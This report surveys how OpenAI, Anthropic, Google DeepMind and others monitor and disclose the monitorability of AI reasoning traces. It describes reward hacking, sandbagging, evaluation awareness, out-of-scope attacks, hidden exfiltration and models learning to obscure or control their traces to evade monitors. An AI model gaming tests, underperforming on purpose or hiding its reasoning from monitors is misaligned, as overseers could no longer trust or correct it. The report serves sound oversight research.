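# Which AI developers monitor their models' reasoning traces, and how far public disclosures can show it

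## Reasoning traces, trace monitoring and how outsiders learn of it

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), is the text that an AI model writes while it works out an answer or an action, before or between the outputs its user sees. The most capable language models now routinely write such text, mostly in ordinary language, so a developer can have a person or, more often, another AI model check it for signs of misbehaviour. This practice is called trace monitoring, and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) all discuss it in their publications. Hardly anyone outside a company can observe its monitoring directly. What the public knows about these three, and about Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, comes from documents written mostly by the companies themselves.

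Older chat models also wrote out intermediate steps if a user prompted them to, but their developers had trained that text, like all other output, to look helpful and harmless. Reasoning models come from a different process, in which a model attempts many tasks and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a high reward. Developers mostly base that reward on the result, not the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a trace may therefore contain things developers penalise in the output, including an intention to misbehave.

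The monitor is usually a second language model that receives instructions on what to look for and the trace, often along with the task and the agent's actions. If the monitor flags something, the system can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review. Blocking works only if the monitor reads the trace before the action takes effect, and a monitor that reads logs later can only detect problems.

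Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a function that fails its tests. The agent reads the test file, edits the function, runs the tests and reports that they pass. An honest repair would involve the same actions, and the new code, which treats a few inputs as special cases, could look like careful handling of unusual values. But in its reasoning trace, the agent has written that the real bug would take too long to fix, that the tests try only three inputs, and then "Let's hack". This scenario is invented, but Korbak and colleagues cite "Let's hack" as an example of what models write in their traces when they misbehave.

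### The case for monitoring and its weak points

The 2025 paper has authority partly because its signatories include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as government and nonprofit evaluators. All of them signed as individuals, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

Their main argument rests on how the networks work. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers for each word or word fragment they write. Information from a later layer can return to an earlier one only if the model writes it down and reads it in again. A long enough chain of consecutive reasoning steps must therefore go through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. If the gravest harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's systems, require long planning, some of that planning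 has to appear in the trace. Their second, weaker argument is that a model tends to think out loud even on tasks it could do silently, and monitors can make use of that habit while it lasts.

Neither reason guarantees detection. A trace can look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays in the network's internal activity, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring in addition to other safety work and warn against a false sense of security.

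They also call the opportunity fragile and name four ways to lose it. More reinforcement learning could let traces drift away from readable language, because it rewards results rather than readability. Developers might also train the trace directly, for instance to be shorter or to avoid offensive content, and so weaken its link to the model's decisions. Training the answer to look good may make the trace look better too, because the same parts of the network write both. Finally, new architectures might reason in internal states and write down little or none of their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a later paper by OpenAI researchers, studies how much models can do without a trace and how well they can control what their traces contain. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces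 as developers scale them up.

Today's reasoning traces are already an imperfect record of how models reach their answers. Legibility is how easily a human reader can follow a trace, and faithfulness is how far the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A perfectly legible trace can be unfaithful. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These figures probably overstate how often traces are unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned explicitly, and that for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were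 rated faithful by other measures. Still, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that even in grade-school mathematics, right answers often come with invalid traces, and more often on harder problems.

A trace can even mislead the monitor. In a simulation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one OpenAI model reviewed records in which another had broken the rules. According to Exame, the reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so these figures are weak evidence of the effect's size. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) likewise reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue, as it is with the coding agent. Studies more often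 find that traces help. In tests for OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read traces did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Uplift is the term for how much better a monitor performs when it sees the trace as well as the actions.

### Four activities under one name

A developer that claims to monitor reasoning may mean any of four things, and they protect against different dangers.

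A developer may read traces during pre-release tests. Staff, outside testers or a model check transcripts for signs that the new model cheats, deceives, or notices that it is being tested. This helps in judging the test itself, but it covers a limited set of artificial situations, and the traces differ from those in ordinary use. Exame reports that an OpenAI study of six models looked for statements in which a model wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated. Such statements appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

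A developer may monitor training runs for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, so that engineers can repair the flaw. But if the developer feeds the monitor's output back into the reward, the model may learn to hide its intentions.

A developer may monitor internal deployment, meaning the use of a model by its own staff and systems, often before public release. Agents deployed this way may write the company's code and run its experiments, so sabotage would damage that work long before any customer saw the model.

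A developer may also monitor customer traffic, where the volume is far larger and much of the concern is about people misusing the model. It can do this only on its own servers. Once it publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, it can't see what happens on other people's machines.

Public statements tend to merge these activities. In a piece on whether models can control their own traces, OpenAI describes traces as a source of valuable signals "during both training and deployment". That accurately describes what traces can offer, but a reader cannot tell from it whether "deployment" means the company's own agents, its paying customers or both, or whether a monitor is running on either.

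Even a developer's claim to monitor one activity leaves open the monitor's coverage, meaning the share of training, testing, internal use or customer traffic on which it runs. Gaps in coverage can matter more than the quality of the monitor. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said its trace monitoring would likely have caught the activity if it had been running.

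### Monitorability and monitoring

Monitorability is how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from a model's traces. OpenAI defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, and calls it two-sided because a score depends on both the monitor and the model being observed. To measure it experimentally, researchers might change something in a model's surroundings and see whether a monitor can find the change's influence in the trace, or set a task with few possible solutions and see whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.

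None of this requires the developer to monitor anything. OpenAI's study compared the company's models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) and a small DeepSeek model, whose full traces outsiders could read. OpenAI could therefore measure how monitorable its rivals' models were without learning whether those rivals run monitors. The nonprofit evaluator METR does similar work. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR gave agents a second task to attempt alongside an ordinary one and asked another model to flag the agents that attempted it. It then measured how detection changed with the strength of each model and with access to the trace.

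The reverse case is just as possible. A company can run a monitor over every internal agent and never publish a score.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, also show that evidence for one claim about a reasoning trace may not support a closely related claim. In one experiment, a jury of three OpenAI models judged analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, but for the main model under study its exact accuracy was only 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by always giving the most common verdict. A fully visible trace had not made the reasoning easy to check. In a second experiment, a monitor correctly distinguished answers that a hint had changed from those it had not, but a rule that looked only at the final answer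 did equally well, so the result did not show that the trace was useful. Li, Ma and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should label each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed.

### Who writes the evidence, and from what access

Most of the public record comes from the developers themselves. A system card (some companies call it a model card or safety report) accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards. The developer has complete access to the model and can choose freely what to include. Davies and Bearman point out that the results rest mainly on private evaluations that third parties find difficult to repeat. A safety framework is a standing policy on which risks the developer tests for and which safeguards apply at each level of capability. It records what the company has committed to do, and the company may write it long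 before a given model exists.

Company surveys let outsiders choose the questions, but they rely on the companies for answers. Independent ratings often draw on these surveys. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They worked largely from public policies, research and disclosures, plus a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. A rating of this kind can compare what companies disclose, but its reviewers cannot inspect the companies' systems, and a company may receive a low grade because it disclosed little or because it did little.

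Developers, victims or investigators write incident reports after something has gone wrong. These reports can include details that a company is unlikely to volunteer in a system card, such as that a monitor was switched off, but they cover only that incident.

The deepest scrutiny comes from inside reviews, in which an outside evaluator examines internal models, logs or monitoring systems on terms the developer agrees to. In METR's pilot assessment of frontier risks, participating companies shared internal models and their raw traces, which is far more than customers get. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, notes that OpenAI's recent reasoning models show outsiders only summaries of their traces, which can omit hesitations and reversals that matter for monitoring. Inside access also has drawbacks. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic,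 OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. AISI had to accept a temporary request from OpenAI to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. In AISI's view, this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

### Five grades of evidence

These sources support claims of very different strength about whether anyone reads a given developer's traces. The claims fall into five grades, from weakest to strongest. A developer can skip grades, for example by announcing a running monitor without having measured monitorability.

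1. Intention stated. A developer or industry body calls monitoring valuable or recommends it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an association of AI developers, urges companies to treat monitorability as a key safety feature. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call it an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, and Pachocki and his co-authors call it "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, its structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Such language hints at dependence, the degree to which a safety conclusion or release decision would change if the traces became unreadable, but it identifies no monitor.

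2. Property measured. Someone has tested how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's traces and published the result. The test may use a different monitor from the one in service, if there is one in service.

3. Monitor said to be running. The developer states that a monitor reads traces in at least one of the four activities. The statement settles that the company claims a practice and leaves its extent open.

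4. Coverage stated. The developer gives the share of some activity that the monitor reads, or names what it leaves out. Outside analysts seldom ask for this. Davies and Bearman set the question aside in their own proposal for what companies should disclose, while noting that red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to defeat a system, have found weaknesses in coverage.

5. Claim checked by an outsider. Someone independent has examined the evidence behind a particular claim, with enough access to have found it false. The check strengthens that claim and no other. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer examined OpenAI's argument that a training mistake had done little harm to its models' monitorability, and judged that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. That is an outside check on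 a claim about training, and it leaves the coverage of OpenAI's monitors exactly as uncertain as before.

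## What system cards report about readable reasoning

When developers discuss reasoning traces in system cards, they mostly report tests of how much a monitor could learn from the traces and, sometimes, how easily a person could follow them. In July 2025, a position paper by Korbak and colleagues urged developers to build standardised evaluations of monitorability and to publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards (recounted in TNW, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum has also called on companies to publish such evaluations. Davies and Bearman examined disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and found results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no standard way of obtaining them. OpenAI's results are the easiest to interpret because it has released much of its test suite.

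### How OpenAI tests monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) describes the evaluation suite that OpenAI now applies to its new models. OpenAI counts 13 evaluations in the suite, across 24 environments. In each test, one model does a task and a monitor answers a question about how it did so. The researchers need to know the right answer to score the monitor, which is hard when the question is whether something influenced the model. They have three ways of finding out.

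In an intervention test, researchers run the same problem many times with and without an added influence, such as a hint. In a hypothetical case, a model picks the hinted answer in 6 of 30 attempts without the hint and in 21 of 30 with it. The hint then explains about 15 of the 21 answers, and a good monitor should detect its influence in about that many. The researchers tell the monitor that the model received the hint in every attempt, even when it did not. This keeps the monitor's instructions the same, so only the model's behaviour differs. In one of these tests, a model learned that developers would not deploy it if it showed advanced cybersecurity knowledge, and its trace included the words "So choose C to be wrong." When a trace contains nothing like this, nobody can tell from that single attempt whether the model failed deliberately or by mistake.

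Process tests use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that nobody can solve without one of a few theorems. Human experts list the valid solutions. In an outcome-property test, the result reveals what the model did. For example, a model that passes the automatic checks on an impossible coding task must have subverted them. The test measures whether the monitor can predict this from the trace.

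The monitor receives only the trace, only the actions (the model's tool calls, the tools' replies and the final answer), or everything. Guan and colleagues treat the actions-only condition as a baseline for how monitoring would work if traces disappeared. Uplift is the gain over that baseline.

They score the monitor with a measure they call g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

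The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because its true negative rate is 0. One that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A monitor that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of case scores about 0.98, however rare the behaviour is. The more familiar F1 score would fall as misbehaviour became rarer, even if the monitor's two rates stayed the same, so a well-behaved model could seem harder to monitor than a badly behaved one.

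Guan and colleagues found that monitors with access to everything did best, and that longer traces were generally easier to monitor. When monitors had only actions or short traces, monitorability was "generally quite low". Results also varied by subject, and OpenAI reports very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can tell that a model is adjusting its answer to please the user. OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the three models from other companies when each ran at the highest reasoning effort its company offered, but this comparison left out every test that requires tools.

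Because length matters so much, a monitorability score describes a model at a particular reasoning effort, the setting that governs how long it reasons. Guan and colleagues show that a developer could replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort and get similar capability from a model that is easier to monitor. This takes more computing, which they call a monitorability tax. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped, and the new reasoning trace revealed more than the answer the model gave to the user.

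Guan and colleagues changed the scoring in April 2026, and the change is a reason for caution about small movements in the published curves. Each intervention test uses 30 attempts with the influence and 30 without. Originally, they kept every problem on which the influence seemed to have some effect. About half the problems with no real effect would pass that filter by chance, and a monitor can't find an effect that doesn't exist. Now they use 18 attempts of each kind to decide whether a problem qualifies and the other 12 to calculate the score. If they used the same attempts for both, chance results that qualified a problem would also exaggerate the effect. The new filter removed an apparent drop in monitorability during one training run. Late in the run, too few problems on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, still showed a real effect for any score to be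 reliable.

Guan and colleagues also explain why OpenAI measures monitorability rather than faithfulness. A model that multiplies large numbers may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace is then incomplete, but a monitor can still follow it by filling in that step. They think monitoring does not require complete faithfulness, which they say may be impossible to measure. The argument holds for steps the monitor can fill in, but not when the missing step is the reason the model chose its answer.

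### OpenAI's results from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-6 Astra

According to Davies and Bearman, the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first from any developer to report uplift as part of a standard model release. The next month, Guan and colleagues announced that OpenAI had added results from the full suite to that card and to the cards for GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. The older cards therefore now include monitorability results that OpenAI had not published when it released the models.

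In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to publish monitorability results in the system cards for future frontier reasoning models for as long as monitorability remains an important layer of its safety strategy. This condition would let OpenAI stop publishing the results if it came to rely less on reasoning traces, even though outsiders would have particular reason to want the results then.

So far OpenAI has kept the promise. In July 2026 it published a card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models with Sol as the flagship, and introduced three more outcome-property environments. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI continued to report uplift. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* highlights a less welcome finding by OpenAI, that Sol is better than its predecessor at shaping its own trace when instructed to. Researchers call this ability controllability. It doesn't show that a model is hiding anything,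 but a model without it would have difficulty hiding its reasoning in its trace.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, both when the monitor saw only traces and when it saw everything, as OpenAI's production monitors do. Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions. Monitors with access to traces still did substantially better than those without, but their advantage must have shrunk over much of the range of lengths, because the score with everything visible fell while the score for actions alone rose. OpenAI plots these averages against trace length and gives no single figure for the decline.

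GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor in these tests, so it evaluated its own traces as well as Astra's. This might account for part of the gap if a model can follow its own writing more easily than its successor's. OpenAI's analysis of the individual environments suggests that most of the gap arises because Astra's traces are shorter, are more often empty or nearly empty, and omit or weaken the evidence that a monitor needs.

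At medium reasoning effort, Astra's traces are substantially shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower in almost every environment. The gap largely closed on a sabotage test called ShadeArena, on impossible coding tasks and on health questions with missing evidence when OpenAI compared longer traces of matching length. The difference in length helps to explain the decline, but anyone running a monitor still has to work with whatever the model writes.

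Length does not explain the gap in two environments, one of which involves destructive actions. In the other, Astra answers a health question after reading a patient's opinion. The opinion shifts its answers, but the trace gives a rationale that looks independent of it. The multiplication example does not cover this kind of omission, because here the monitor cannot supply the missing reason. But Astra's final answers to these health questions acknowledge the patient's opinion more often than Sol's do, so a monitor that reads only the answers does better with Astra than with Sol.

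On impossible coding tasks, Astra scored lower even when the traces compared were short and of similar length. OpenAI attributes most of this difference to where the monitor draws the line between suspicious and acceptable reasoning, and the rest to mildly euphemistic language. Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers Astra's wording more ambiguous and consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but does not treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

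The higher scores for monitors that see only actions need the same scrutiny. On ShadeArena, Astra and Sol smuggled out the same confidential figures. Astra scored better because it hid them more clumsily, and OpenAI states that Astra's intention to conceal them was no weaker. On a test of whether a model had waited for the user's consent, Astra's advantage came mostly from two cases in which the monitor misjudged Sol. One model can therefore score higher than another because it is more open, because it hides things less skillfully, or because the monitor misjudged the other model. Readers can tell which explanations apply to Astra only because OpenAI examined individual cases and published what it found.

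#### Work without a trace

OpenAI also tested which tasks Astra can do without writing any reasoning, and found that their range had "greatly expanded". Some tasks required an immediate numerical answer, to keep the model from reasoning elsewhere in its output. When the model does a task without written reasoning, a monitor can read only its actions.

AISI, the British institute, measured the change using a time horizon for competition mathematics, which is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. The time horizon was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, a more than eightfold increase. AISI cautions that Astra may have met some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. Competition mathematics is also very different from the office and coding work in which an agent might do harm. Still,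 the argument that dangerous plans must pass through the written trace depends on how much a model can work out without one, and in this test Astra solved much longer problems without a trace than its predecessor did.

OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off. Astra sometimes writes an empty trace anyway, even in the standard tests.

Davies and Bearman note press reports that Astra uses a "looped transformer", a design that lets a model do more reasoning before it has to write anything down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed these reports. It writes in the card that it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its traces. This leaves open whether a new architecture helped Astra do more without a reasoning trace, an ability that OpenAI reports grew together with control.

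The models' control over their traces increased steeply. OpenAI measured it with CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks that each pair a question from an established benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lower-case letters. In the results OpenAI gives, which are for the question-answering part, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or word fragments), GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra could follow complicated rules over very long traces, or write about an unrelated scene and still answer correctly. Its control increased particularly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had not seen this with earlier models and was still investigating it when it published the card.

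AISI ran its own test of control and found that Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Both tests found a large increase, but Sol scored 16.1% in the other test. Neither of Sol's scores is very informative outside its own test, particularly since control weakens as traces get longer.

#### What outside testers could read

AISI could generally understand Astra's raw traces, but found them more compressed than those of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, with more phrases of unclear meaning. It expects that some of these phrases would make sense to a reader with the right context. Its analysis covered single exchanges, and it has preliminary evidence that traces become harder to read later in long tasks. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that ordinary users receive were missing. AISI had intended to use such summaries for monitoring in its own cyber evaluations.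 It had limited time with the model and could not complete tests of agents, so it makes no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of those days. At the second-highest effort setting Apollo examined, Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence about how the model would behave in general, partly because Astra so often recognised the tests. Apollo needed the traces to make that judgement. It could not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the most natural comparison, because it had no access to Sol's traces.

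Readable traces can also show what a model considered before it broke a rule. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, some of Astra's runs were selected as likely to go out of bounds. In every one of these, Astra discussed in its traces which targets were in scope, and it often attacked out-of-scope targets anyway. It also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI could not establish whether this affected what Astra did.

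In tests where OpenAI pushed the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside ordinary text.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published with the card, lists the decline as one of seven points about the launch. But it stresses that the findings about evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and readers could easily assume that this explains the whole decline. Astra's scores also fell on the standard suite, which gave it no such instruction.

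OpenAI released Astra because other tests found it more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. In one test, which simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor that raised those flags relied on reasoning traces, the count could depend partly on how much each model's traces reveal, and a model that reveals less could receive fewer flags for the same conduct.

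### Anthropic's cards

Anthropic published three relevant cards in September 2026. The earliest, *System Card* (2026), covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of a single model. They therefore count as one data point on whether Anthropic's models are becoming easier or harder to monitor. Fable is available for general use and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed on 22 and 28 September.

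Davies and Bearman find that Anthropic reports scores on legibility, faithfulness and uplift alongside the performance of its monitors, but defines and measures them in its own way. Its faithfulness results come from its Automated Behavioral Audit, which includes a score for unfaithful thinking. The scores show unfaithful thinking consistently in its models, though less of it in the more powerful ones. At least on Anthropic's own measure, this goes against the worry that traces become less trustworthy as models grow more capable.

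How reassuring this is depends on which kinds of unfaithfulness the measure can detect. Davies and Bearman distinguish several. A model may settle on an answer first and construct the reasons afterwards, which testers can investigate with planted hints. It may also need the extra computation that comes with writing a trace, even though the words do not reflect that computation. Researchers test for this by altering or removing parts of the trace to see whether performance drops, as it should if the model relies on their content. Finally, the exact wording may carry hidden information, in which case paraphrasing the trace should make the model do worse.

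No single test catches all of these, and Davies and Bearman conclude that no leading developer reports a suite of tests that does. A falling score for unfaithful thinking suggests that the failures the audit can detect are becoming less common, but it may be weak evidence about the others.

To measure uplift, Anthropic uses SHADE-Arena, in which an agent has an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, and a monitor tries to catch it. Anthropic compares how well the agent escapes detection when the monitor has access to its reasoning and when it doesn't. It also reports stealth results from LinuxArena, a similar test set in simulated production software, and monitor performance on a range of adversarial datasets. Davies and Bearman count this as reporting uplift, and the design does measure the right thing, which is how much Anthropic's monitor would lose in this test if it could no longer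 read the traces. However, it covers deliberate sabotage and not the subtler influences, such as a patient's opinion, that OpenAI's intervention tests cover.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had "slightly increased" control over its traces compared with Claude Mythos Preview, with the prompt that worked best. OpenAI also found an increase, but Anthropic's was much smaller, judging by the companies' own descriptions. Davies and Bearman add that Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's about whether traces will remain a good guide to its models' reasoning, particularly for the Mythos class, its most powerful.

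### Google DeepMind's cards and the legibility scale

Google DeepMind calls its main document for Gemini 4 Argon, published in October 2026, a Safety & Security Report. Davies and Bearman quote its conclusion that Argon's monitorability is "more challenging compared to past models" but that its traces are "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". These findings are compatible, because Astra's results show that a monitor can become less effective when traces get shorter or when a model relies on them less, even if the remaining text is still readable.

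Google DeepMind is the only one of these developers that reports legibility in the form Davies and Bearman recommend. The scale comes from a 2025 paper by Scott Emmons and colleagues, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. It rates how well a person who knows the user's language could follow the reasoning without outside help, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model assigns the scores, and researchers calibrate it against human ratings. Without this calibration, the model might give high scores to compressed text that another language model can read but a person can't.

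Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish the average score for traces from tasks the model solved, broken down by type of task. This average would reveal a general drift away from readable language, but it could hide a few unintelligible traces among thousands of clear ones. It also leaves out the tasks the model failed, where its reasoning may have been more confused.

The scale measures only readability. A legible trace can still be unfaithful, so a legibility score needs to be reported with a faithfulness result. Google DeepMind discloses less about faithfulness than its two rivals. According to Davies and Bearman, it does not systematically report faithfulness evaluations in its frontier safety reports, although its researchers have published separate work on the subject.

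Google DeepMind reports on detection and uplift for Argon. Its tests compare monitors that see only actions, only traces, or both, as OpenAI's do. They include LinuxArena, a version of it built on an internal codebase, and honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Google DeepMind also assessed Argon's control over its own traces and found it no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's after adjusting for trace length. OpenAI made the same adjustment and found a large increase in Astra. If both measurements are right, making models more capable does not inevitably give them greater control. But each company tested only its own model, with its own methods, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

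### Why uplift figures from different developers do not compare

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report some form of uplift, but it is not a sound basis for ranking them. An invented example shows why. Two companies test the same agent with the same monitor on the same 200 runs, of which 100 contain sabotage and 100 do not, and they get the same results.

| What the monitor sees | Sabotage runs it flags | Honest runs it clears | g-mean² |
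|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 0.57 |
| Actions and trace | 80 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 0.60 |

With the trace, the monitor catches 20 more saboteurs but also raises 20 more false alarms. The first company reports the uplift as a 0.03 increase in g-mean², while the second reports it as a 20-percentage-point increase in the share of sabotage caught. Although their results are identical, the first company's traces look almost useless and the second's look very valuable.

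Next, suppose the second company switches to more blatant sabotage, such as deleting a security log. The monitor now catches 95 of 100 cases from actions alone, so reading the trace can add at most five. Uplift falls sharply even though nothing about the agent's reasoning has changed. OpenAI's account of Astra includes this distinction. Its tests indicate that monitors can recognise many highly destructive acts from actions alone, but an action-only monitor can hardly distinguish sandbagging (deliberate failure) from lack of ability.

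Uplift also depends on the monitor. OpenAI found that more capable models generally make better monitors, and that extra reasoning by the monitor improves its results faster when it can read the agent's trace. Two companies could therefore report different uplift for the same agent because one used a better monitor or let it reason for longer.

Davies and Bearman find that the published results differ in task coverage, experimental conditions and metrics, and conclude that these differences limit direct comparison. Even results from evaluations with the same name may not be comparable. OpenAI includes ShadeArena as one environment in a broad suite and scores it with g-mean², while Anthropic uses SHADE-Arena as a standalone stealth evaluation.

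The same caution applies to comparisons within a single company. OpenAI's 2025 study used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, and the Astra card uses GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed its filter for intervention tests between the two, and it leaves out environments where a model produced too few cases to score. The Astra card's comparison between Astra and Sol is sound enough to support the finding of a decline, but it would not be sound to compare a score from a 2025 chart with one from the new card.

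A shared test would remove some of these obstacles, and OpenAI has supplied part of one. In April, Guan and colleagues released most of the suite's datasets and the code for calculating g-mean², partly so that other developers could start reporting their models' monitorability. They withheld the tests that use private or restricted data, and their software for running the evaluations is an example that OpenAI does not maintain. Another developer could still run the public tests on its own models, but it would have to use the same monitor for the results to be comparable. At the frontier, that would mean letting a competitor's model read the developer's raw traces.

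### Meta, xAI and Mistral

Much less evidence is available about the other Western developers. Davies and Bearman audited only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which they consider arguably the leading three. Their finding that at least one developer has reported each of their indicators therefore does not cover Meta's report on Muse Spark, xAI's cards for its Grok models or Mistral's documents. OpenAI's comparison of models from different companies also omits these three developers, since the outside models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Neither source supports ranking Meta, xAI or Mistral above or below the developers that publish results on monitorability.

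## What developers disclose about training on reasoning traces

A monitorability score describes a model after training, and how far anyone can trust the model's traces depends partly on how the developer trained it. For example, if the developer penalised the coding agent for writing "Let's hack", the agent could learn to hack without saying so, and the developer might take the lack of such remarks as a sign of good behaviour.

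The concern about training on reasoning traces goes back to March 2025, when Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published experiments that made a trace monitor part of the reward in reinforcement learning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) reports that this could improve task performance and reduce unwanted behaviour to some degree, which might tempt developers to try it. But models could also learn to leave the unwanted behaviour out of their reasoning while still engaging in it. The roadmap adds that companies may face legal pressure to leave no incriminating traces visible.

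In later experiments, some models learned to disguise their reasoning, while others kept writing readable traces under pressure. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) offer an explanation in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the text of the trace. The two parts conflict when a trace cannot truthfully describe the work that earns the output reward and still earn the trace reward. The coding agent faces this conflict because it needs the hack to pass the tests but loses reward for describing it. A rule that traces must be in capital letters creates no conflict, since the agent can still describe its hack in capitals.

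The team trained models on two tasks, planting backdoors in code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. In the coin task, a length penalty alone was enough to reduce it, because the penalty led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty, even though nobody had asked it to hide anything. Models were also much harder to train with conflicting rewards, so light pressure on traces may have little effect.

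Training can also make traces more useful to a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a procedure that substantially restored monitorability in models where compression or pressure from a monitor had degraded it, and improved it in undamaged models. The procedure uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. If developers adopt such methods, a promise never to train on traces will no longer clearly be the best policy, and outsiders will need to know what the training rewarded.

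### OpenAI's accidental grading

In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compared what four developers had said about training against reasoning traces. OpenAI had claimed not to do it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had said nothing about it. METR published OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5 in its evaluation of that model.

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its recent models had received rewards from graders that could read their reasoning traces. A grader is a language model whose score for an attempt at a task feeds into the reward. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI found the error after it built a system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that could read traces scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI fixed the reward pathways and found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

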